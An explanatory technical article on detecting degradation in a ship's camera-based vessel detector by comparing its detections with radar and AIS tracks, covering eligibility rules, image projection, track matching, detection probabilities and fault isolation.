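# Checking a ship's camera detector against radar and AIS to reveal when it is failing

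## What the check compares and why a camera detector needs it

Some ships carry an automated lookout made up of cameras and a camera detector, a neural network that marks vessels and other objects in the images. On a clear afternoon, such a ship's radar might show an echo two miles ahead. The Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, might identify a ferry at the same spot. A camera covers that part of the horizon, but the detector marks nothing there.

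Most of the possible explanations are harmless. A moored tanker may be blocking the camera's view of the ferry, or the sun may be low behind the ferry. The detector may have lost the ferry for half a second and be about to find it again. The software that compares the sensors may have searched the wrong patch of the image. But the detector may also have stopped working properly, in which case it will miss the next vessel too, perhaps one that radar and AIS also miss. One missed ferry is not enough to tell which explanation is right. It can help to count how often the detector misses across many vessels that radar and AIS report and the camera ought to see, and to check whether it misses them more often than it used to.

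That question concerns the health of the detector, whereas people usually compare sensors at sea to get one better picture of the traffic. When the camera and the radar conflict, the software then has to decide which report to believe about that vessel. Thombre, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Sensors and AI Techniques for Situational Awareness in Autonomous Ships*, also give perception the job of monitoring the integrity of the sensor system itself. Costa de Oliveira, Sill Torres and García-Ortiz (2022), in *Recent Advances in Sensor Integrity Monitoring Methods*, distinguish information integrity, which is whether a given piece of data is correct within expected limits, from system integrity, which is whether a system performs as it should. Whether the ferry is there is a matter of information integrity, and the check collects many such cases to learn about system integrity. The same review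 found that researchers had developed integrity methods thoroughly for satellite positioning but had done little to extend them to other kinds of sensor, although integrated navigation systems on ships do cross-check position and heading.

### What each channel measures

A camera records many frames a second, and the detector draws a box around each object it classes as a vessel. The box gives a good bearing and a vessel type, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, a review of ship perception, rate the range of an ordinary camera as medium and the range of radar and AIS as long. They say that rain, snow, haze, low light and glare spoil its images. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) adds reflections and spray.

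Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to find the distance and bearing of whatever reflects them. The antenna on a typical ship turns once every two or three seconds, and software joins successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. A track doesn't include the type of vessel. *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sets minimum detection distances. With no rain or waves to interfere, a radar 15 metres above the sea should detect a ship of more than 500 gross tonnage at 8 nautical miles, and a 10-metre boat without a radar reflector at 3 to 3.4 nautical miles. A ferry at two miles is therefore easy to detect.

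Rain and waves shorten those distances, and wooden boats and floating debris may return too little echo to detect in any conditions. The effect of rain depends on the wavelength. X-band radar, which uses shorter waves, detects small targets better, while S-band works better in bad weather. Radar can work well in fog thick enough to blind a camera, so Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that X-band "will fail in poor visibility conditions". Their own comparison table lists X-band's natural sources of interference as sea clutter, rain and snow.

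AIS differs from both because the other ship supplies the data by broadcasting its own position. How often it broadcasts depends on the type of set and on what the ship is doing. Under *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), the International Telecommunication Union's current technical standard, the Class A sets on large ships report every 10 seconds at up to 14 knots, every 6 seconds between 14 and 23 knots, and every 2 seconds above that. At anchor the interval is normally 3 minutes. The simpler Class B sets report every 30 seconds at 2 to 14 knots. A ferry at 20 knots covers about 60 metres between reports, and a yacht with a Class B set at 10 knots covers about 150.

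Many vessels do not broadcast AIS. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of shore-based cameras, notes that larger vessels and passenger ships must carry it but small craft need not. Crews enter the vessel's name and type by hand, often unreliably, and some vessels switch AIS off or send false data. The VHF data exchange system, a successor to AIS, should become an accepted alternative on 1 January 2028. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, it adds authentication to reduce the risk of false signals.

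Shipowners buy camera detectors largely because of these gaps. In August 2026 SEA.AI, which makes detection software, and Anschütz, which makes bridge systems, agreed to combine their products. MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026) explained that radar can miss small or low targets and that AIS shows only vessels with an active transponder. The check therefore tests the detector mostly on larger vessels, which appear on both radar and AIS and which the ship least needs the detector to find.

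### Three kinds of camera trouble

A ship's camera can develop hardware or lens faults, such as salt drying on the lens window, pixels failing, a cable working loose, or a knock turning the camera a few degrees. Most of these faults leave some trace in the image or the signal. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey that draws many of its examples from road vehicles, points to established methods for identifying sensor faults and to backup sensors as a remedy. Ship radar already has this sort of protection. The IMO radar standard calls for an alarm when the picture freezes or a signal fails, and for a way to detect in service when performance has dropped significantly below a calibrated standard set at installation.

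A detector can miss a vessel even when the camera is working perfectly, the image is sharp and the scene is ordinary. Ferreira and colleagues call such mistakes in-distribution errors, because the image resembles those its network was trained on. Even the best detectors make them. The leading model in their survey scored around 63% on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, by a measure that rewards both finding objects and avoiding wrong detections. A network's internal settings do not wear out, so if these errors become more common, something around the network has probably changed. A software update may have brought in a worse model, a new camera setting may have altered the contrast, or the local traffic may include vessels that look unlike those in the training images. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that was trained on summer scenes and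 must then detect people in winter clothes.

A detector can also fail when it is used outside its operational design domain, meaning the conditions of light, weather, traffic and place for which its designers built and tested it. A detector for daylight coastal work may find little on a foggy night even though neither the camera nor the network has broken. The fault lies in relying on it in those conditions. The MASS Code, which IMO adopted in 2026 for ships that run with little or no crew, has a section on the operational envelope and operational design domain, and an adjacent one on the fallback state.

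Ferreira and colleagues warn against assuming that a detector works well inside that domain and fails outside it, since some unfamiliar images are harmless and some familiar ones produce errors. The three problems can also look alike. For example, a film of salt on the lens blurs a ship much as haze does. But they need different remedies: cleaning or repair for the lens, a corrected or earlier version of the software for the network, and a change in how the ship operates for the conditions.

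Of the three, poor performance by the network is the most likely to go unnoticed. Frames arrive at the normal rate and with normal exposure, and the network processes each one on time and outputs a list of boxes. If it misses the only vessel in view, the list is empty, just as it would be for a healthy detector viewing an empty sea. Hardware tests still pass because the hardware is working. The confidence score that detectors attach to each box does not help either, because a missed vessel has no box and therefore no score. Ferreira and colleagues also point out that networks can be wrong with high confidence.

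Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, use the term "silent failure" for confident wrong output with no crash or error code, and they measured how often it happened to a simulated road vehicle. Their safety rule required the vehicle's camera detector to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule in 31 and gave no internal sign of trouble in any of them. In one of these, low sun flooded the camera for about a second and a half, and the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The figure of 31 depends on how hard the designers made the runs, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for ships, but a ship's camera detector can also fail without warning.

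A shipowner also cannot easily look up how often a given product misses an object. In its 2024 *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, Germany's maritime and hydrographic agency (BSH) said it knew of no independent studies comparing the devices on the market. It relied on the makers' own product descriptions and cautioned that these might be biased.

### From one mismatch to a rate

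A runtime monitor watches a system in operation and raises an alarm when its behaviour departs from what is expected. Some look inside the neural network, as *TRIM* (2026) does for detectors that work on laser scans. A check against radar and AIS needs only the camera detector's output and the radar and AIS data.

The monitor counts trials, which are opportunities for the camera to detect an eligible target. An eligible target is a radar or AIS track that the camera should be able to see. Each trial ends in a hit or a miss. The disagreement rate is the share of trials in a period that end in a miss, so 6 misses in 40 trials is a rate of 15%.

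Some misses are normal for any sensor. The IMO standard accepts a radar that shows a target in 8 scans out of 10. A detector also has an ordinary miss rate, and only a departure from that rate is evidence that it is failing. As an invented example, suppose a healthy detector misses one eligible target in ten, a degraded one misses four in ten, and the crew initially assumes a 1% chance that the detector has degraded. After a single miss, that chance rises to about 4%. After 8 misses in 20 trials, it rises to about 84%, since a healthy detector would miss that many only about once in 2,400 sets of 20. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but twenty successive frames of the same ferry behind the same tanker are closer to one trial than to twenty.

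The monitor can raise a false alarm while the camera detector is working as specified, or it can miss a real degradation of the detector. Yang and Wang's monitor, tested on a simulated vehicle, raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which by their calculation still allows a true rate of up to 3.6%. It caught 29 of the 31 silent failures. In the two it missed, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

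In both cases, the monitor judged the detector mainly by the detector's own output, so a steady, confident mistake looked fine. Yang and Wang proposed a further rule that compares the network's label with what the object actually is. That information is available in a simulator but not to a vehicle on a real road. Radar and AIS partly fill this gap for a ship by providing evidence from outside the camera that a vessel is there.

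Turning that evidence into an alarm takes six steps, in this order:

1. Select the radar and AIS tracks that the camera should have been able to see, given their range and size, the light and the weather.
2. Match each of these eligible targets with the camera's detections. This is association, deciding that reports from two sensors refer to the same object.
3. Attribute the misses. The camera may be at fault, but so may the radar, the AIS data or the matching, and heavy rain can degrade several sensors at once.
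4. Set the threshold, the disagreement rate at which the monitor raises an alarm, with enough trials behind it to mean something.
5. Test the check on known faults and on healthy operation before anyone relies on it.
6. Respond to an alarm with a fallback, a change in operation that the crew or the designers have planned in advance.

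## Deciding which vessels the camera should have seen

A disagreement rate means little unless the camera had a fair chance of seeing every vessel in the count. SWZ Maritime's *LR assesses AI navigation tech in live trial* (2026) describes a trial of a camera detector on a small container ship that sailed 828 nautical miles from Italy to Malta. Orca AI, the detector's maker, reports that the detector found 98.6% of 739 "relevant targets", or all but about 10. That result depends on which vessels counted as relevant. In a hypothetical case where the detector also missed 40 faint vessels that nobody counted, including them would lower the share to below 94%.

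Rules that are too loose include vessels that no camera could have seen, which causes false alarms. If the rules are too strict, only large, close ships count. Even a badly degraded detector may still find those, so its failure could go unnoticed. The designers should fix the rules in advance, and the software should apply them to the radar and AIS tracks without using the detector's output. Otherwise, a vessel could be left out of the count because the detector missed it.

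### Which tracks count

The camera can only detect a vessel that is in the picture. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches camera detections with radar and AIS, tested on data from a ship off Zhoushan in eastern China. The ship's camera is 12.5 metres up, takes images 1,920 pixels wide and covers 62.82° horizontally, or about 31° on either side of the bow. A vessel tracked at 33° is out of view, and one at 31° may have half its hull outside the frame, so the rule needs a margin of a couple of degrees. From 12.5 metres the horizon is about 6.8 nautical miles away, and a hull beyond it starts to drop out of sight while AIS still reports the ship.

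The vessel also has to be large enough in the image. The calculation starts with the camera's focal length, expressed in pixels:

focal length = image width ÷ (2 × tan(half the field of view)) = 1,920 ÷ (2 × tan 31.41°) ≈ 1,572 pixels

A vessel's width in the image is then roughly the focal length times its length, divided by its range. For a 62-metre ferry, side-on at 2 nautical miles (3,704 metres):

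width = 1,572 × 62 ÷ 3,704 ≈ 26 pixels

From ahead, the same ferry shows only its 14-metre beam and covers about 6 pixels. A 10-metre boat seen side-on at that range covers 4. AIS gives a vessel's length and beam, and large ships also broadcast their heading, so software can work out which side faces the camera. A vessel that appears only on radar has no reported length, so it's safer to leave it out unless it is very close.

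Many detectors shrink the image before the network processes it. In an image shrunk to 640 pixels wide, the 26-pixel ferry is reduced to 9 pixels. When Liu and colleagues gave their network the full 1,920 pixels, its score rose from 91.0% to 94.0% on a common detection measure, and from 55.9% to 63.0% on a version that also rewards tightly fitting boxes. The rule should therefore count pixels in the image that the network receives.

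The lens matters just as much, so each camera on a ship needs its own limits. Gorad, Hassan and Särkkä (2023), in *Vessel Bearing Estimation Using Visible and Thermal Imaging*, mounted two cameras on a Baltic cruise ferry. Their daylight camera had 1,920 pixels across 20° and would show a 62-metre ferry about 91 pixels wide at 2 nautical miles. Their thermal camera had 320 pixels across 19° and would show the same ferry about 16 pixels wide at that distance.

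A vessel that passes these tests may still be hidden from the camera. A 200-metre tanker, side-on at 1 nautical mile, blocks about 6° of the horizon, enough to hide a ferry a mile behind it that takes up only 1°. The software can work out such overlaps from the radar and AIS positions and the ships' dimensions, and it can find headlands and breakwaters on the chart. It can't account for a blocking vessel that appears on neither radar nor AIS, so the count of vessels the camera should have seen will still include a few hidden ones.

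The last rule concerns light and weather. The designers need a proven range for each combination of vessel size and conditions, such as a 60-metre ship at dusk in light rain. They could borrow the criterion in ISO 16273, a standard for ships' night-vision equipment. According to the *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors* (BSH, 2024), the standard requires that a human observer using the equipment detect a specified target nine times out of ten under voyage conditions. The proven range could likewise be the greatest distance at which the detector found nine in ten vessels of that size in those conditions.

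A proven range applies only to one camera with one version of the network. The network in NavEYE scored 58.4% on ship images after training on everyday photographs, and 91.0% on the same images after further training on ships. Updating the network could also change the proven ranges.

The monitor also needs weather data, which should not come from the camera alone. If the software estimates visibility from the image, it may classify salt on the lens as haze and not count any of the misses that the salt causes. A visibility meter, the time of day and the sun's position are better evidence. If nobody has proven a detection range for the current conditions, there are no eligible targets. The monitor should then show the crew that it has no trials, because a count of zero misses would be falsely reassuring.

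### Claimed range and observed range

The BSH report by Schmid, Portier and Herrmann (2024) gives some reasons not to take the proven range from the maker's brochure, though that would be easier. In 2023 BSH surveyed 26 camera products, 15 of which had AI detection. In autumn 2023 and spring 2024 it compared an AI-supported system at sea with the night-vision equipment already on the ships, in the German Bight off Germany's North Sea coast.

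The AI system was SEA.AI's Sentry. The company's brochure, *SEA.AI SENTRY* (2024), lists maximum detection ranges of 700 metres, 3,000 metres, 7,500 metres and the horizon, apparently for increasingly large objects. According to a note in the brochure, ranges may vary with the weather.

Schmid and colleagues found that the built-in detection helped the crew, especially at night. By day, two vessels more than 1,000 metres away were easy to detect on either the daylight or the thermal camera. That is well short of 7,500 metres, so it doesn't test the claims of longer range. Small objects were harder to detect. Waves, rain and spray hid or weakened the lamp on a man-overboard device, which could be visible for only a split second, and the researchers expect the same trouble with a half-sunken container or a whale. In another test, an observer staring at the screen could hardly make out a buoy,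 but the picture came from a night-vision system without object detection, so the result isn't evidence against the Sentry. The researchers concluded that classification (telling one type of object from another) was not yet reliable.

A brochure's "up to" range cannot determine which vessels the camera should have seen, because it leaves out how often the detector succeeds at that distance and how much range it loses in rain. The trials are more than two years old, and the products have probably improved since then.

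BSH has continued testing at sea. Hansa's *Sea rescuers carry out tests with modern equipment* describes a cruise under a new moon in force 5 to 6 winds. The sea rescuers who took part argued that a laboratory cannot reproduce the combined effects of waves, weather and darkness. Tiedt (2026), in *BSH*, reported plans for further night trials with unlit objects east of Heligoland in late March 2026.

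### Where the vessel should appear

For each eligible target, the software must predict where in the image the vessel should be. It first corrects for time, because the vessel's last AIS report may be several seconds older than the image. The software moves the reported position forward, along the reported course and at the reported speed, to the time of the image. Liu and colleagues aligned their sensor data this way at one-second intervals. The predicted position will be wrong if the vessel has turned since its last report.

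An AIS position is that of the ship's satellite antenna, which on a 300-metre ship can be more than 100 metres from the middle of the hull. The ship broadcasts the distances from the antenna to its bow, stern and sides, so the software can correct for this if the crew entered them properly. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025) goes further and shifts the AIS position to fit the left, right and bottom edges of the detector's box. A monitor should do that only after it has matched the position to a box, because the shift could make the position fit the wrong one.

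Next comes the heading. From the two ships' positions, the software calculates the true bearing of the other vessel, then subtracts its own ship's heading to get the bearing relative to the bow. It must use the heading, which is where the bow points, and not the course over ground, which is where the ship is actually going. A ship that makes 10 knots through the water across a 1-knot current moves nearly 6° away from its heading. Mixing up the two would shift every expected position by about 157 pixels in the NavEYE camera. (The NavEYE paper calls this angle course over ground but takes it from a gyrocompass, which measures heading.)

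When a ship with a forward-facing camera pitches by 1°, the whole scene moves up or down by about 27 pixels. Roll rotates the picture, and a 5° roll moves a vessel near the edge of the frame by about 70 pixels. An inertial measurement unit senses these motions, but only five of the 11 night-vision products in the BSH review used one. Schmid and colleagues also strongly recommended connecting such cameras to the ship's gyrocompass.

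With those corrections made, projection into the image is one line of trigonometry:

horizontal position = image centre + 1,572 × tan(relative bearing − the camera's mounting angle)

The table shows how far small errors move a vessel's expected position in the NavEYE camera's image. The delay is three seconds, uncorrected by the software, and the ferry is the 62-metre one, crossing the view at 20 knots.

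| Range (nautical miles) | Ferry's width in the image | Shift from 1° of heading error | Shift from a 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 pixels | 27 pixels (16 m) | 52 pixels (31 m) |
| 1 | 53 pixels | 27 pixels (32 m) | 26 pixels (31 m) |
| 2 | 26 pixels | 27 pixels (65 m) | 13 pixels (31 m) |
| 4 | 13 pixels | 27 pixels (129 m) | 7 pixels (31 m) |

A heading error shifts every vessel's expected position in the image by the same number of pixels, which is a quarter of the ferry's width at half a mile and twice its width at 4 miles. A delay matters most for nearby vessels, but hardly at all for one coming straight towards the camera, because its bearing doesn't change.

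Some systems work in the other direction and project the detector's box onto the sea. The software draws a line from the camera through the bottom of the box and finds where it meets the water. Kreis and Kiefer, in *Real-Time Fusion of Visual and Chart Data for Enhanced Maritime Vision* (2025), tried this as a baseline for matching buoys in camera images to buoys on the chart, and warn that even minor errors in the camera's orientation can cause significant errors in the estimated location. From 12.5 metres up, the waterline of a ship 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) away is only 0.19° below the horizontal. A pitch error of up to 0.1° either way could put that ship anywhere between 2.4 and 7.7 kilometres away. It's usually safer to compare positions in the image and rely mainly on bearing.

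Gorad and colleagues compared their camera bearings with AIS on the Baltic ferry and found a typical error of 0.43° for the daylight camera and 0.28° for the thermal one. Combining the two and smoothing the result over time reduced the error to 0.17°. The comparison rests on a single passing ship, because AIS data for the others were missing. The smoothing used later images as well as earlier ones, so a live monitor would have to wait for those later images or have a larger error.

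They had calibrated the cameras' angles by hand against AIS bearings. Kreis and Kiefer's method instead updates the heading offset and focal length during operation, and only when a match has very high confidence. Charted buoys suit this well because the chart gives their positions without radio delay. *Improved Vision-to-Chart Buoy Association with Learned World-to-Image Projection* (2026) describes a small network trained to predict where a buoy should meet the water in the image, given its distance, its bearing and the ship's motion. The method came second in a competition, but the paper's conclusion warns that waves and spray can hide the base of the buoy in rough seas.

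### Gating and assignment

The prediction will never be exact, so the software matches only boxes within a region around it, called the gate. The expected errors are a reasonable basis for the gate's size. Suppose that, at 1 nautical mile, the heading is uncertain by 0.5° (14 pixels) and the timing by one second (9 pixels). Liu and colleagues, in their review of ship sensors, put the accuracy of an AIS position at about 10 metres, or 8 pixels at that distance. If the errors are independent, they combine to about 18 pixels. A gate that allows for three times this error extends about 55 pixels to either side of the prediction, which is roughly the width of the ferry.

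With a narrow gate, the software fails to match vessels that the detector found and counts them as misses. A wide gate can hide real misses. If the detector misses the ferry but finds a fishing boat beside it, the software may pair the boat's box with the ferry's track and record a hit.

The monitor must also match radar tracks to AIS tracks. NavEYE compares latitude, longitude, speed and course, dividing each difference by its typical error before combining them into one number, the Mahalanobis distance. It rejects pairs with a distance above 3. The assumed position error is 0.005°, or about 560 metres of latitude, so two tracks could be 1.7 kilometres apart and still pass if their speeds and courses agreed exactly. Speed and course are therefore important for telling nearby ships apart. With position alone, 63% of the method's pairs were correct. Adding speed and course raised this to 83%,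 which still leaves one pair in six wrong. This makes it risky for the monitor to combine a position from radar with a length from AIS when the two may belong to different ships.

Radar can also merge vessels that are close together. The same sensor review gives X-band radar a bearing resolution of 0.5° to 1°, and 1° spans 65 metres at 2 nautical miles. Two boats both at that range and less than 65 metres apart may produce one radar echo but two camera boxes.

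When several boxes fall inside several gates, the software has to choose among the possible pairs. Matching the closest pair first can leave a vessel unmatched unnecessarily. Suppose the gate is 8 units, track A is 2 units from box 1 and 3 from box 2, and track B is 3 from box 1 and 9 from box 2. If the software matches A with box 1 first, B has no available box within its gate and counts as a miss. Pairing A with box 2 and B with box 1 matches both vessels, with a total distance of 6. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance.

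NavEYE uses it to match radar with AIS and to match the combined tracks with camera detections. For the camera, the mismatch score of a pair is a weighted sum of the differences in bearing and distance. Bearing has a weight of 0.60 or 0.65, depending on the type of water. The software estimates distance from the height of the bottom of the box in the image, because nearer ships appear lower. This estimate is crude, but it usually puts near and far ships in the right order. The formulas don't correct for roll or pitch.

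The test data came from 135 minutes of sailing on one route, through open water, narrow channels and ports or anchorages. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled 5,541 correct matches between boxes and tracks, and measured how many each method reproduced.

| Matching method | Open water | Narrow channels | Ports and anchorages | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate projection | 75.0% | 22.4% | 16.3% | 34.5% |
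| Bearing only | 75.6% | 12.6% | 18.2% | 32.3% |
| Bearing and distance, nearest match | 96.5% | 68.6% | 60.7% | 73.1% |
| Bearing and distance, lowest total cost | 96.5% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 83.1% |

In open water, the choice of assignment method made no difference because ships were far enough apart. In ports, the better method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. The simpler methods did badly in crowded water because several ships were almost in line with one another, and camera mounting errors made this worse. The researchers set the weights and gates separately for each type of water, so using the same settings for the whole voyage might work less well.

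Even 83% is a problem for a monitor, because some of the one in six failed matches will look like misses by a healthy detector and others will hide real misses. A designer could start by counting trials only in open water, or only for vessels with no neighbour at a similar bearing. This excludes much of the traffic near ports, but a small count of reliable trials is more useful than a large one in which the software often confuses the ships. The shares of unmatched vessels measured elsewhere also point to matching problems.

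### A detection probability for each situation

A ferry that barely passes the pixel limit at dusk is much easier to miss than a ferry half a mile away at noon, but the eligibility rules classify each target only as eligible or ineligible. The detection probability should therefore have a separate value for each combination of range, size, light and weather.

Larsen and Mathiassen (2026), in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, measured what happens when software ignores this. They used recordings from an uncrewed vessel's radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but did not test a camera. The radar updated 0.8 times a second and covered 50 to 1,612 metres, except for a blind sector astern. The lidar updated 10 times a second but was reliable only out to 50 metres.

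The tracking software gave each possible vessel a weight. Whenever a sensor update did not detect that vessel, the software multiplied its weight by one minus the detection probability. With a fixed detection probability of 0.4 everywhere, each lidar scan that missed the vessel cut its weight by 40%. About 12 lidar scans fit between two radar updates. For a boat 500 metres away, which the lidar could not detect, those 12 scans reduced the weight to 0.2% of its earlier value, so the software dropped boats that the radar was tracking well.

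Larsen and Mathiassen scored the results with HOTA, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a tracker finds each vessel and keeps the same identity for it. With the fixed probability, adding lidar to the radar lowered the score from 74.3 to 42.0. In the recording with more distant traffic, it lowered the score from 85.6 to 10.1.

They then introduced DetectorContext, an addition to the open-source tracking software Stone Soup that supplies a different detection probability for each situation. The lidar's probability was 0.95 within 50 metres, 0.2 from 50 to 80 metres and zero beyond. The radar's was 0.4 within its coverage and zero in the blind sector. The combined score rose to 80.1, and to 81.4 when the expected rate of false echoes also varied with the situation.

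Like that lidar, a camera delivers many frames a second and finds nothing in most of the area that radar and AIS cover. With one fixed probability, the monitor would penalize the detector for every frame in which a ship was behind a headland or beyond the camera's range. The lidar's values can't be reused for a camera, because a camera's range is different and depends on light and weather. Larsen and Mathiassen set their values by hand from the known geometry, tested them on two recordings, and left hidden vessels and land for future work.

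Video-tracking research has dealt with hidden objects, though not specifically at sea. *A Bayesian Filter for Multi-view 3D Multi-object Tracking with Occlusion Handling* (2020) multiplies the detection probability by a small number when another object blocks the camera's line of sight. *Visual Multi-Object Tracking with Re-Identification and Occlusion Handling* (2024) lowers the probability gradually, depending on how much of the object is covered and how small it is in the image. It treats the object whose box extends lower in the image as the one in front, which also works on flat water.

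These probabilities give the number of misses to expect from a healthy detector. Suppose the detector misses six targets in 40 trials. Thirty trials involve nearby ferries in daylight, with a detection probability of 0.95, and 10 involve distant ships at dusk, with a probability of 0.6. A healthy detector should miss about 1.5 of the first group and 4 of the second, or 5.5 in all, so six misses are normal. If all 40 trials had involved nearby ferries in daylight, the expected number would be 2, and a healthy detector would miss six or more only about once in 70 such sets, assuming independent trials. The probabilities have to come from counted trials with that camera in known conditions, although software can also adjust them during a voyage.

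## Working out whether the camera is the channel at fault

When a detector misses more vessels than expected, the fault may lie elsewhere. The radar may be tracking a patch of rain, another ship may be broadcasting a wrong position, or an error in the ship's own compass may make the software search the wrong part of the image. Fault isolation means working out which component caused the disagreement. The best first step is to check which sensors reported the vessel and which did not.

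| What the sensors report | Likely explanations | What this suggests about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and AIS, but not the camera | The detector missed the vessel, something hid it, or the software searched the wrong part of the image | Strong evidence against it if this keeps happening |
| Camera and radar, but not AIS | A small boat without AIS, a set that the crew switched off, or lost messages | It found the vessel |
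| Camera and AIS, but not radar | A weak echo, a blind sector, or interference from rain or waves | It found the vessel |
| AIS alone | A false or outdated position, a vessel behind a headland, or heavy rain affecting both radar and camera | Very little |
| Radar alone | An echo from waves, rain or a buoy, or a real boat that the detector missed | Very little |
| Camera alone | A wave or reflection marked as a vessel, or a real boat with no AIS and a weak echo | Perhaps a false detection, but not a miss |
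| All three, with every camera match off by the same angle | A knocked camera, a wrong heading, or heading data that arrive late | It is finding the vessels, but the software expects them elsewhere |

Only when radar and AIS both report a vessel that the camera doesn't is there strong evidence that the detector is at fault. Radar and AIS get their information in different ways, so a false echo will rarely match a false AIS position in place, speed and course. Once the software has ruled out hidden vessels and bad matches, a missed detection is the most likely remaining explanation.

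Relying on radar alone can make a healthy detector seem faulty. Suppose the detector misses 5% of real vessels, and 10% of the tracks that appear only on radar are false echoes. It will seem to miss all the false echoes as well as 5% of the real vessels, which adds up to 14.5% of those tracks, nearly three times its true miss rate. If only 0.5% of the tracks that appear on both radar and AIS are false, the apparent rate is about 5.5%. False radar echoes also become more common in rough seas, so a detector checked against radar alone would seem to get worse whenever the wind rose. The software should still log radar-only tracks separately, because they include small boats that the ship badly needs the detector to find.

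### When every match is off by the same angle

A knock that turns the NavEYE camera by 3° moves every vessel about 82 pixels across the image. The gate calculated earlier for a vessel at 1 nautical mile extends only 55 pixels to either side, so the software would record a miss for every vessel at that range even though the detector had found them all. Each miss would come with an unmatched box the same distance away in the same direction, so the software should check for a constant offset before it counts misses or unmatched boxes.

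Comparing the sensors in pairs helps locate the cause. The camera and the radar both measure bearings from the ship's bow. AIS supplies geographic positions, which the software converts into bearings using the ship's heading. If the heading is wrong, the camera and radar still agree, but the AIS bearings differ from both. If a knock has moved the camera, the radar and AIS agree and only the camera's bearings are off.

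The errors caused by late data depend on how the ships are moving. On a ship turning at 30° a minute, heading data that arrive two seconds late are wrong by 1°, and the error disappears when the ship steadies on its new course. Late AIS data shift the plotted positions of moving vessels by different amounts but don't affect those of anchored vessels.

### Why two sensors cannot locate a fault

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) discusses a comparison between a road vehicle's camera and its lidar. If the two disagree about what is ahead, either at least one of them is wrong or the comparison has given a false alarm, and the result doesn't show which. If both sensors miss the same obstacle, the comparison may still pass.

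A third sensor can show which sensor is at fault if only one of the three is wrong. If the camera is faulty, it disagrees with both radar and AIS, which agree with each other. The camera and AIS agree with each other but not with radar when the radar is faulty.

This reasoning fails when two sensors go wrong together. Heavy rain, for example, can hide a ferry from both the camera and the radar. AIS then disagrees with the other two, even though it is the only one that is right. Suppose each sensor fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors fail together about once in 3,400 checks. If rain also disables the camera and radar together 2% of the time, double failures become nearly 70 times as common.

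A simple majority vote would also be a mistake on a ship. A report of a vessel is usually stronger evidence than the absence of a report, since many vessels carry no AIS and some return little radar echo. If only the camera detects a kayak, the vote would wrongly reject it two to one.

### Diagnostic graphs

In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2021), Antonante, Spivak and Carlone worked out how many faults a set of comparisons can identify. They adapted a theory that computer scientists had developed for finding faulty processors in a group, and tested their method on a simulated road vehicle.

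In the diagnostic graph, each node is a component that produces an output, such as the camera's list of obstacles. Each link is a consistency test between two nodes. For obstacles, the test fails if one sensor reports an object within the other's field of view and the other has no matching object. A program then looks for the set of faulty nodes that would explain the test results.

With *n* nodes, the number of faults that the graph can always identify is at most:

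(n − 1) ÷ 2

Two nodes therefore allow no faulty nodes, three or four allow one, and five allow two. The healthy nodes have to outnumber the faulty ones, because a group of faulty nodes that agree with each other could otherwise look like the healthy group. Having enough nodes doesn't guarantee that the faults can be identified. To identify two faults, for example, each node needs tests from at least two others, and the tests must be spread widely enough across the graph.

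The researchers first tried the method on randomly generated 15-node graphs in which up to five faults could be identified. It found every faulty node when there were five or fewer. With more than five, it still detected that there were faults but became worse at locating them.

They then simulated a car running Apollo Auto, Baidu's open-source driving software, with an overturned truck blocking the lane, a scene based on a 2020 crash in Taiwan. The graph had four nodes: camera, lidar, radar, and the combined output of all three. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 14 of the 20 runs that included it, and the car crashed each time. The monitor gave a serious alarm when sensors disagreed about something in the car's own lane.

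| Conditions | Serious alarms with a collision imminent | Serious alarms with none imminent | Average time from failure to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, midday | 100% | 0% | 4.2 s |
| Clear, night | 99.4% | 0.6% | 3.7 s |
| Rain and fog | 91.5% | 8.5% | 4.0 s |
| Traffic | 95.0% | 5.0% | 4.1 s |

According to Antonante and colleagues, the alarms would have prevented nearly all the crashes. The two percentages in each row add up to 100, so they seem to describe how many alarms were justified, not how many failures the monitor caught. Rain caused the most unnecessary serious alarms because Apollo sometimes mistook patches of wet road for obstacles. Four seconds may be enough to stop a car, but a large ship can need minutes.

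The researchers also compared outputs from successive moments, which doubled the number of nodes to eight and let the graph identify two faults. But a camera that stays broken has a faulty node at both moments, so it alone accounts for both faults the graph can identify.

In a separate test, the car received false GPS data for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. The monitor detected every failure. It correctly identified the faulty components in 46% of cases when it used comparisons over time, and in none when it didn't. The false GPS data had also corrupted the car's combined position estimate, so there were two faults in a graph that could identify only one. The same could happen on a ship if the software compares the camera with a combined track that already includes camera data, because a camera error could then appear on both sides of the comparison.

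The 2022 paper increased the number of tests to 18 by comparing six pairs of outputs for three types of error: missing or false obstacles, positions more than 2.5 metres apart, and different labels. The test for missing or false obstacles only compares how many obstacles each sensor found. If a ship's detector missed a ferry but marked a wave as a vessel, the totals would match and the test would pass. Matching individual vessels avoids this problem.

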